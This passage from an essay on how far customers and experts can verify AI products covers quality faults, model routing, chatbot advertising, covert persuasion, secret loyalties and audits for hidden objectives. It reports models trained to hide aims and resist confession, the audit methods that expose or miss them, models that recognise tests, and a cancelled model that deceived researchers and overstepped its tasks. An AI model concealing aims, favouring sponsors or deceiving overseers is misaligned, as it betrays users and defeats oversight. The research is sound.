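The audit's greatest limitation is that it treats the model's maker as the trusted source. It can show that a reseller's product differs from OpenAI's, but not that OpenAI is supplying what it advertised. A customer could store a record when a model is released and repeat the test later. She would learn whether something had changed, but not whether the change mattered.

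### When the maker's own product changes

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude began complaining, correctly, that its answers had become worse. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public record of the incident, reports that one fault affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, and that its impact grew from August 29. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) notes that Anthropic had already reported faults lasting 56.5 hours in its Opus 4 and 4.1 models.

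On September 17 Anthropic published a postmortem that blamed three separate technical failures. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the system sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code into some answers, and chose lower-quality responses too often. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems.

Part of the explanation is that the early complaints looked like normal variation, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports. The pattern was also confusing, because three faults overlapped in a service that ran on three kinds of hardware. Rare faults hardly affect a test score. Suppose a model normally gets 80 percent of a 1,000-question test right, and a fault ruins one answer in a hundred, or 10,000 of every million that customers receive.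 Its expected score falls only to 79.2 percent, and luck alone can easily move the score on such a test by a whole point.

Some users suspected that Anthropic was saving money at their expense. The company replied that it never intentionally lowers quality because of demand. The faults support this, since putting broken code into answers saves no money. But customers could not have known this at the time, because a request that goes to the wrong server by mistake produces the same bad answer as one that a company diverts to cut costs.

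OpenAI, by contrast, changed models on purpose. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced that ChatGPT would use a router, a program that selects which version of the model answers each message. Fortune (2025) describes versions built for speed and others that reason for longer. The router therefore diagnoses what each customer needs, as a mechanic does. Subscribers pay the same fee whichever version answers, so OpenAI saves money whenever the router picks a cheaper one, and subscribers will have trouble telling whether their question needed a more capable one.

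The following month, users found that ChatGPT sometimes switched models mid-conversation, even when they had chosen a particular one. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI was testing a system that sent messages on "sensitive and emotional topics" to models designed to handle them with extra care (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The switches were temporary and made message by message, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's earlier announcement described such switching as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress", a much narrower category.

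Paying customers had chosen one model and received another, though saving money was probably not the motive and a person in distress may well have received a better answer. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that customers could not turn the switching off or easily tell when it happened.

Users' complaints had some effect in both cases. Anthropic thanked its users for detailed reports that helped it find and isolate the faults. OpenAI explained its policy, and by the time of a later question-and-answer session, at least some rerouted answers carried a label naming the model that produced them. But that session drew more than 1,200 comments, most of them sharply critical, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI's staff answered only a small fraction. Users still objected that the company switched models without their consent.

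Complaints therefore seem to work best when the company agrees that the problem is a mistake. They also depend on customers having something to compare with. Long-time users of Claude could remember better answers, but someone who first subscribed in late August would have assumed Claude normally performed this way.

### What proof and pricing can settle

Special hardware could show which model answered. Some recent chips can run a model in a sealed area and issue a signed statement of exactly which software and model they ran. Cai and colleagues tested this with a small Llama model. It slowed the chip's text processing by about 15 percent when the chip handled one request at a time, but by less than 3 percent when it handled 64 at once, which is closer to how providers work. Customers would have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. The signed statements would expose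 compressed models and occasional substitution, which the other tests often miss, whether the provider made the model or resells it. However, the provider must agree to use the hardware and must publish enough about its software for outsiders to interpret the statements.

The same kind of hardware could count the tokens in visible text and prove the count to customers. Charging by the character would also keep bills for visible text honest, and it is much simpler. For hidden reasoning, Hoque and colleagues explain that a trusted counter is not enough, because a provider could feed it text that the model never generated while answering. The proof would have to cover the whole computation. Purely mathematical proofs of this kind exist, but they still require a great deal of computation for large models.

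Honest providers have some reason to offer such proof, since it would let them charge for a quality that customers currently cannot see. Large developers could also demand it in their contracts. A company that wants to prove its chatbot is loyal has no comparable statement to offer.

Even perfect proof would give customers only verifiability, which did little good by itself in the 2011 experiment. A signed statement would not have prevented Anthropic's software faults, because it would have correctly shown that the chip ran the faulty software. It could show that a router sent a question to the cheap model, but not that the question needed the expensive one. It could also show that a model produced 2,624 tokens of reasoning, even if 500 would have been enough. A fixed price per answer would remove the motive for this padding, but the provider would then earn more by limiting the model's reasoning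 too much.

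## Can customers tell whose interests an AI serves?

A signed statement from a chip can prove which model recommended a savings account, but not why the model recommended it. The account may pay the best rate, or the bank may have paid for the recommendation, and the customer would read the same words either way.

An assistant can serve someone other than its user openly or almost invisibly. Suppose a man asks a chatbot where to put his savings. In order of increasing subtlety, any of these might happen:

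1. A bank's advertisement appears in a box below the answer, marked as sponsored. He can see it and ignore it.
2. The answer itself recommends the bank because the bank pays for this, and nothing tells him so.
3. The company behind the chatbot runs its own savings service, and the chatbot tends to recommend it. No outside sponsor pays anything, so there is no advertising contract for anyone to find.
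4. He goes on to ask about taxes on savings, and the chatbot gives slightly more room to the arguments that the company's owner favors.
5. The chatbot has a hidden instruction to favor a particular person, company or government, and acts on it only when the subject comes up. On everything else it is a good adviser.

The labeled advertisement is hardly disloyal, because a loyal system is only required not to act *covertly* for someone else. In the other cases, the customer may come away completely satisfied.

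### Why one conversation reveals so little

A biased answer can be defensible on its own. Suppose two hotel chains are equally good. An impartial assistant recommends each half the time, while a disloyal one recommends its sponsor 60 percent of the time. A traveler who asks about five trips may become suspicious if the assistant recommends the sponsor four or five times. But this would happen to 34 percent of travelers with the disloyal assistant and 19 percent with the impartial one, so it is weak evidence of disloyalty.

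She would need about 200 such recommendations to have a good chance of telling the two assistants apart. A researcher with 10,000 answers could do it easily, because the sponsor would appear about 6,000 times instead of 5,000, and luck would rarely change either number by more than 100.

Real hotel chains differ in quality, however, so a sponsor may deserve its recommendations. The researcher therefore also has to know what an impartial assistant would have recommended. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing the sponsors at random, but neither a customer nor an outside auditor can do that with a real product.

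### Advertising in ChatGPT and its rivals

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. By August it had launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan see them, while subscribers to the more expensive plans do not. The company matches each ad to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and responses to ads, so someone researching recipes might see an ad for meal kits. It does not place ads near sensitive topics such as health and politics.

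OpenAI makes three main promises about ads, and customers can't check them equally well. It promises to label ads and keep them visually separate from the answer, which a user can confirm by looking. It also promises that ads do not influence the answers, which is a credence quality. Finally, it promises that advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks, and never see conversations. This is a Potemkin attribute, which only an inspection could confirm.

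Outside researchers could partly test whether ads influence answers. Free users can opt out of ads if they accept fewer messages a day, so researchers could ask thousands of questions from free accounts with ads, ask the same questions from free accounts without ads, and compare the recommendations. The test would miss any bias that OpenAI applied to both groups.

In March 2026 the company reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is weak evidence that the company keeps its promise, since users would also go on trusting a chatbot whose bias they couldn't detect.

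Rivals have made different choices. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of ads. Google shows ads in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reported that Microsoft's Copilot and Quora's Poe were already using people's chat histories to personalize ads. Customers who dislike visible ads can therefore pay to avoid them or switch providers, and many people seem to dislike them. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) describes a small survey from April 2025 in which 31 of 48 people called ads in AI answers unacceptable and only two called them acceptable.

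### When the advertisement is inside the answer

Several experiments have tested chatbots that work promotions into their advice. Tang and colleagues gave 179 people a chatbot that, in most versions, mentioned products suited to the conversation. Some versions included a "sponsored" link, which about half of the people shown it did not notice. Participants using GPT-4o, the better of the two models tested, found the chatbot more credible and helpful with unlabeled ads than with no ads, perhaps because some mistook the product links for sources. Many participants called the ads manipulative once they learned about them. One participant had asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise, and it had said no.

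In a larger study, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each picked a book to receive from a real catalog. They used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot using one of five leading models. The researchers secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored," so people who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

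Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any promotion and, if so, which books they thought were promoted. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no promotion. The detection score is the average across participants.

| How the researchers promoted the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
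| Search page ranks them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot lists them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade but hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Position in the list made little difference, but persuasion nearly tripled the share who chose a sponsored book. The labels and warning reduced that share by less than 6 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Hiding the intent made detection rarer but halved the sponsor's gain over the 20 percent baseline. A company that fears exposure therefore has some reason to hold back, though it could still double its sponsors' sales.

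It is less clear that the participants were worse off. Because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, those books were on average as good as the others. At the end, participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points. But real sponsors aren't chosen at random. The companies willing to pay most for a recommendation may be those that earn most from each sale, and their customers may be paying more than they need to.

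In those experiments, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead examines how models behave when an operator merely suggests that they favor a sponsor. Twenty-three models acted as travel assistants. When a user asked for a flight, the model could recommend either a cheap one or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. Eighteen recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

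Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight in 83 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 percent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. On average, models recommended it more often to users who seemed well off (64 percent) than to those who seemed poor (49 percent). A careful shopper on a tight budget might therefore see less of the bias toward sponsored flights than the better-off users her complaints would protect.

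Claude 4.5 Opus, which looked most loyal on this test, did badly on another. When it recommended a sponsored option to a user who had asked for a different airline, it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for GPT-5.1. The study shows that a business could get disloyal advice from most of these models just by suggesting it. It does not show that any travel site gives such instructions, and companies have since released newer models.

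Users can reduce this problem when the facts are easy to compare. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight test on twelve models and found that a short user request, such as asking for a comparison table, sharply reduced sponsored recommendations. A table probably helps because it puts the prices side by side, turning a credence quality back into a search quality. It would help much less in choosing a surgeon or school, because no single column can show which is best.

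### Influence on opinions

Owners may also want to influence what users believe. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed at once because the claims had nothing to do with their questions.

Subtler influence is easier for customers to miss. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that a widely available model systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This fits what users saw in July 2025, when Grok 4 displayed its web searches and some were for Musk's opinions. xAI said the model had inferred on its own that it should align with the company, and xAI changed the model's instructions. If the searches had been hidden, users could have learned little about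 this influence from the answers alone.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured what a company might achieve by such methods. They built a chatbot, recruited American voters to use it for four weeks to get accustomed to it, and then divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot had a secret instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

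Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion on a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, too little to distinguish from chance. A single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was just detectable, at about a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect.

The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income and did so in only about 3.4 percent of conversations. Forty percent of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added features to the site to encourage talk about the economy. Its remarks were also brief. But their rarity does not fully explain the chatbot's smaller effect, because even the users who received an argument changed their views only about a fifth as much as people who had the open conversation.

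Users also seem to have sensed something, since they rated their chatbot 0.12 points more biased on a five-point scale than people with the unmodified chatbot rated theirs, and were slightly less willing to keep using it. This gives the market view some support, because a company that pushed harder would presumably put off more customers. But the difference was so small that the researchers could detect it only by averaging over hundreds of people. During the eight weeks, users with the covert chatbot sent about as many messages as the others and trusted their chatbot about as much. Unlike customers of a real product, they also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasion.

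Undetected influence can be stronger when the conversation is already about the subject being slanted. The chatbot had to bring up basic income itself, but someone who asks which phone to buy has invited a recommendation, and the whole answer can be slanted. A side experiment by Velez and colleagues supports this distinction. They paid participants to discuss social media with either a balanced chatbot or one instructed to present it favorably. Relative to the balanced chatbot, the favorable one moved opinion by almost half as much as the open conversation about basic income did, and more than half of that effect remained three weeks later.

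The study also tested only one instruction on one subject. A company could train a slant into its model, or tilt many answers in the same political direction, although a broader tilt would give auditors more chances to find it. Even the 1-point shift, if it is real, amounts to 100,000 people among 10 million users, enough to decide a close election.

People resist persuasion better when they know its purpose. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Without a label, the chatbot moved their views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent notice that they were talking to an AI made no difference, probably because nearly everyone already knew. When the notice also said that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and quoted its instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

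That is a much larger effect than the "Sponsored" labels had on book buyers. The political notice may have worked better because it explained how the chatbot was meant to influence people, including that it had been instructed to conceal its goal. Or people may guard their political opinions more closely than their choice of a free book. Either way, users could make good use of knowing whom a chatbot serves, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that such a notice depends on what the chatbot's company reports, and can mislead.

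### Loyalties that even the seller may not know about

*AIs with Secret Loyalties* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without disclosure to the businesses that deploy it, its auditors or its users. The actor might be an executive at an AI company or a hostile state. Researchers have shown that models can have such loyalties and that tests that only question the model can fail to detect them.

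Most customers could not detect a hidden loyalty in an AI model. If a model favored a government only in rare circumstances, repeated use, reviews and word of mouth would all make the model seem trustworthy.

Market discipline may keep a company honest, because customers can punish it for cheating them, but it does not deter an employee or a foreign intelligence service that tampers with the model without the company's knowledge. The company would still have reason to guard against tampering, because it would lose business if a hidden loyalty were discovered. How well specialists with access to the model's inner workings can find hidden aims matters more to customers than anything they could learn by chatting with it.

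### What the law asks of human advisers

People have long relied on advisers with divided loyalties. In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors to pose as clients of financial advisers. Some had portfolios that reflected mistakes profitable to advisers, such as chasing funds that had recently done well. Others had portfolios that ran against the advisers' interests, such as a sensible mix of funds with very low fees. The advisers often reinforced the profitable mistakes. They also recommended actively managed funds with higher fees, even to clients whose portfolios were already cheap and well diversified.

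A real client would have had trouble noticing. Suppose she invests $10,000 for thirty years in a fund that earns 5 percent a year after fees, when a cheaper one would have earned 6. She ends up with about $43,000 instead of $57,000, or about a quarter less. But she sees that her investment has more than quadrupled, and may well recommend the adviser to her friends. The auditors could see the pattern because they took similar stories to many advisers and deliberately varied the portfolio.

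The law responds to this problem by imposing a duty of loyalty on some professionals, including lawyers and trustees. These fiduciaries must put the client's interests first, and must avoid conflicts of interest or get the client's informed consent to them. In common-law countries, a client can generally recover a secret commission from a fiduciary even if the advice was good and the client lost nothing. That rule suits credence goods because a court may be unable to tell whether a recommendation was slightly biased, but can establish that the adviser took money from the fund he recommended.

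The duty does not cover everyone customers consider an adviser. In the United States, people who sell investments on commission have traditionally faced a weaker standard than registered investment advisers. Customers' protection therefore depends on which kind they are dealing with, and many may not know.

### The proposal for loyal AI

Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI Loyalty*, proposed applying a similar standard to AI. People assume that a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser acts in their best interests, and may assume the same of an AI assistant even if its design contains conflicts of interest. Under the proposal, a system is loyal to the degree that its designers minimize those conflicts, make the remaining ones transparent and put the user's interests first. Aguirre and colleagues consider ways to achieve this, from market forces to strong regulation, and expect loyal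 products to have a competitive advantage.

That advantage depends on customers being able to tell a loyal product from one that only claims to be loyal. They may be able to tell indirectly, from how the seller earns its money. Some investors choose advisers who charge a fee and take no commissions, and some users may prefer a chatbot funded by subscriptions for the same reason. Subscription funding removes one motive for disloyalty, but a company without advertisers can still favor its own products or its owner's opinions.

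Loyalty is also hard to define. Dazza Greenwood of Stanford's center for legal technology gives the example of Bob, who asks his AI agent for the best dishwasher for his needs and budget (*Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents*). A loyal agent would put Bob's stated interests first and compare the machines on objective information. But what people say they want can differ from what is good for them, as users' liking for flattery shows.

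The conflict is sharper when the customer and the user are different people. Suppose an employee asks her office's AI assistant whether she has grounds for a complaint against her manager. Her employer pays for the assistant and may want to know about her question. *Designing Loyalty*, an issue brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, notes that it matters to both individuals and businesses whether the developer, the business deploying an agent or its user decides how independently it acts. A company's lawyer owes loyalty to the company, and when its interests conflict with an employee's, he should make clear to her that he is not her lawyer. An office assistant could similarly tell her that it does not act on her behalf. That would be only a partial answer, but she would at least know to ask someone else.

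Other conflicts involve people who are not customers. A user may want help hiding income from the tax office, which even a loyal lawyer would refuse to give. Even lawful loyalty can have bad results when one system serves millions of people. A navigation assistant that sends each driver down the same quiet street may serve each of them well at first, but soon the street is jammed and its residents can't sleep. The same model may also advise a landlord and his tenant about their lease. A law firm would normally have to turn one of them away, but a chatbot company will not know that both are its customers.

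A strict duty would also cost money. Advertising pays for part of OpenAI's free service, and a rule against every conflict of interest might leave people who cannot afford a subscription with a worse assistant or none. Clearly labeled ads beside the answer may be a reasonable bargain for them, provided that advertisers don't influence the answer.

Finally, someone has to be answerable for the duty. *Fiduciary Principles in AI* (2023), a draft conference paper, proposes using the duties of loyalty and care to make AI systems act in users' best interests, but a court can only order a person or a company to pay. The law of secret commissions works because there is a payment to find, whereas a model that learned in training to prefer its maker's products may have done so without anyone paying for it or intending it. To cover such cases, the law would have to require companies to check their own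 models for favoritism, including favoritism that earns them money.

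## Can experts judge an AI system's safety when customers cannot?

Requiring companies to check their models for hidden favoritism works only if specialists can detect it, and safety raises the same problem. If experts can tell a safe system from a dangerous one by examining it, safety is an ordinary credence quality, like pesticide in a carrot, and someone can test for it and publish the result. Otherwise, safety is closer to a Potemkin attribute, and customers have to rely on someone who watched the company build the system.

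### What experts look at

Experts draw on four kinds of evidence:

- The system's behavior. Testers give it thousands of questions and tasks, and try to trick it into doing harm.
- The model's internals. A language model consists of billions of numbers, and researchers have tools that partly translate its calculations into concepts a person can read. They need a copy of the model or the company's help.
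- Training records. The data and the scoring rules may show what the model learned to aim for.
- The company's processes, such as who approves a release and how staff monitor the models they use themselves.

Customers can collect only a little of the first kind, while outside evaluators get more. Before Anthropic deployed Claude Mythos 5.1, the nonprofit METR assessed how well the model could do AI research. The assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee (METR, 2026). METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, during which it could read the model's reasoning. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

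No customer sees that much, but most of the evidence came from the seller.

### Searching for a fault that someone planted

When auditors find nothing wrong with a real model, nobody can be sure whether they missed something. Researchers therefore sometimes train a model to have a secret fault and ask other people to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model the hidden aim of getting high scores from the software that rates answers during training, whether or not this helped the user. First they trained it on invented documents that described 52 quirks of such software, including higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit all but five of these quirks. The model exploited those five too, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of tricks. Finally, they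 trained it not to reveal the aim.

Four teams who did not know the aim had up to three days to investigate. Three could examine the model's internals and search its training data, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth could only send the model messages, as a customer can, and failed to discover it.

This result suggests that certifiers could judge a system's safety when customers could not, but a real audit would probably be harder. The training data contained documents describing the quirks, so a team that searched it well could find much of the answer there. A company whose model acquired a bad goal by accident would have no such documents. One team's failure is also weak evidence about what customers can find out.

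Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) produced much more evidence in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviors, and taught them not to confess. One behavior was a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. The auditor was an AI agent, so it could begin each investigation with no memory of the previous ones. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

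The table shows how often it succeeded with some of these tools.

| What the auditor could do besides chat with the model | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Read transcripts from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Alter the model's internal calculations to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Get many answers whose opening words another AI had chosen | 51.6% |
| Get many messages that the model wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
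| Get many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

The last method worked best because a model trained to withhold information when it answers questions may still output that information when it continues a passage of text. Companies that sell chatbots generally do not let customers use their models this way.

Chatting was enough to expose behaviors that appear in ordinary answers, such as flattery and self-promotion, but it worked badly for behaviors that appear only on certain subjects. One model expressed skepticism about AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, but succeeded 8 times with one tool for reading the model's internals and 14 times with another.

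But more access did not always help. Some tools produced false leads, and the auditor often failed to use good ones. The hardest models to audit had learned the behavior from examples and then received the stronger training against confessing. The auditor succeeded with these models only 22.2 percent of the time across all the tools, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than about 2 percentage points.

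Those figures affect how much a buyer could learn from a certificate. Suppose one new model in ten has a hidden fault, and an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 58 percent of such faults, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 10 percent to 4.5 percent. If it finds 22 percent, the chance falls only to 8 percent, so the certificate is of very little use.

A more capable auditor would probably do better, since this one ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. But Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that faults planted by brief extra training may be easier to find than faults that develop more diffusely. A real auditor with ten suspicions would also have to work out which one was right.

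Some aspects of safety are therefore ordinary credence qualities. For example, a competent laboratory can measure how often a model gives dangerous instructions on request. A concealed aim that affects the model's behavior only in rare circumstances is closer to a Potemkin attribute.

### When the company doesn't know either

A farmer knows how he treats his animals, so an inspector can find out by visiting the farm, but an AI company's records may not show whether its model is safe. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly." Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. A company can therefore train a model to behave well, confirm that it does so in situations like those in training, and still be wrong about how it will behave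 elsewhere.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes.

Companies also overlook simpler things. Anthropic's August 2026 report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons, which the company had not noticed earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Customers had no reason to notice it either, since a missing filter doesn't affect ordinary requests. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives the company credit for revealing mistakes it could have kept quiet, on the presumption that it is not leaving out the worst of them. Readers cannot check that presumption.

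Experts can also run out of time. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, took six hours to find a way around the safeguards meant to stop people using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for hacking. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that outside testers had confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not test the final version properly. The institute therefore had to take OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

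### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has also checked what Anthropic says about its own risks, especially the risk from using AI to speed up AI research. If models do much of the work of improving their successors, those successors may become more powerful faster than people can test them, so Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this acceleration. The company reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

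The first of these reviews concerned Anthropic's report of February 2026, which concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR (2026) found the report's evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no." An ordinary reader could have seen that the report was reassuring but could hardly have judged whether the survey supported its conclusion.

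In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, but less than twofold. In a private version that METR could read, Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it said the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions and reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

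In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the August report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. A difference as small as that between 1.97 and 2 can decide whether a company has triggered its own safety commitments.

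METR wrote this review as part of an 11-week investigation of the speedup itself, between August and October. Its staff examined performance data on released and unreleased models, computing records and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

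According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This motive is reasonable and perhaps even safety-minded, but the redactions leave the public to trust METR's conclusions instead of checking them.

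Redactions on this scale are avoidable. METR assessed the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early in 2026, and reported that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*). Anthropic had the right to veto publication of another review, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. However, they based their review solely on the company's internal report, so they could judge the report's argument better than its facts.

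### What companies learn before customers do

In September 2026 OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to launch in October. The company had expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. But in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

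The case counts in favor of trusting sellers, because OpenAI gave up sales even though customers would quickly have noticed that the model could do more on its own and many would not have noticed the deception. But outsiders do not know exactly where OpenAI set its standard or how narrowly earlier models had met it. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, subscribers could not tell from using it how far OpenAI had corrected the canceled model's faults.

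Outside experts depend on employees to show them where to look, and a dispute at OpenAI the following month concerned this dependence. On October 9 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust." It said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It gave no further details, but said its work required a high degree of trust.

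The three researchers give a different account. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter said he had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also fear that OpenAI's statements about the firings have discouraged other employees from disagreeing openly.

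Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. Both could be partly true, since a company can have a legitimate policy on secrets and still enforce it more strictly against employees whose disclosures embarrass the company. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may tell evaluators less after seeing them. METR also needs the companies' cooperation in other ways. It says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to their models and let it use them for free (METR).

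### Do large business buyers do better?

A bank buying a chatbot for its customers has more leverage than an individual, because its purchasing team can refuse to sign until the seller answers its questions. The bank will typically want an independent report on the seller's data security, a promise not to train models on the bank's data, and advance notice of changes to the model. It may also ask for the documents that AI companies publish about their safety tests, or for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage their AI systems. But a company that manages its systems well can still produce a model with a fault it has failed to find.

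The bank can also run its own trials. The 30,000 conversations that would take one user more than eight years would cost the bank $600 at 2 cents each, plus the cost of judging the answers. If none of them produces a serious failure, the bank can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, it would need 3 million conversations, which would cost $60,000.

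These calculations assume that the test conversations resemble the real ones. A bank knows what its customers usually ask about, so it can probably catch a chatbot that misquotes overdraft fees. It is much less likely to find a fault that appears only in unusual situations, because testing more of the usual conversations doesn't help. A bank looking for hidden aims has roughly the same access as the team that failed in the 2025 experiment. A business that runs a model with openly available weights can also study the model's internals and have it continue plain text, but it rarely gets full training records.

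Expertise protects buyers only if they use it, and even AI researchers bought mislabeled models from unofficial resellers. A bank that tests a model thoroughly has little reason to publish the results, because rival banks would benefit without paying for the tests.

Large buyers are therefore better than individuals at detecting failures that would cost them money. Their tests protect other people less reliably. A bank that fears leaking account details will test for leaks, but it has no business reason to test whether the same model would help a stranger attack a hospital's computers.

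### Harm to people who are not customers

A buyer may know exactly how dangerous a system is and still decline to pay for a safer one. Suppose a safeguard adds $1 a month to a subscription's price and prevents harm that averages $5 a month per subscriber. If only 10 cents of that harm would fall on the subscriber and the rest on other people, a fully informed subscriber still saves a net 90 cents a month by choosing the cheaper, more dangerous product. The other people at risk might gladly pay for the safeguard, but most of them don't know they are at risk, and they have no contract with the seller.

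A danger that threatens everyone, including the customers, still gives each customer little reason to switch to a safer product. If a product has 10 million subscribers, one who switches to a safer rival barely changes the risk she faces, and she gets almost the same protection if others switch and she does not.

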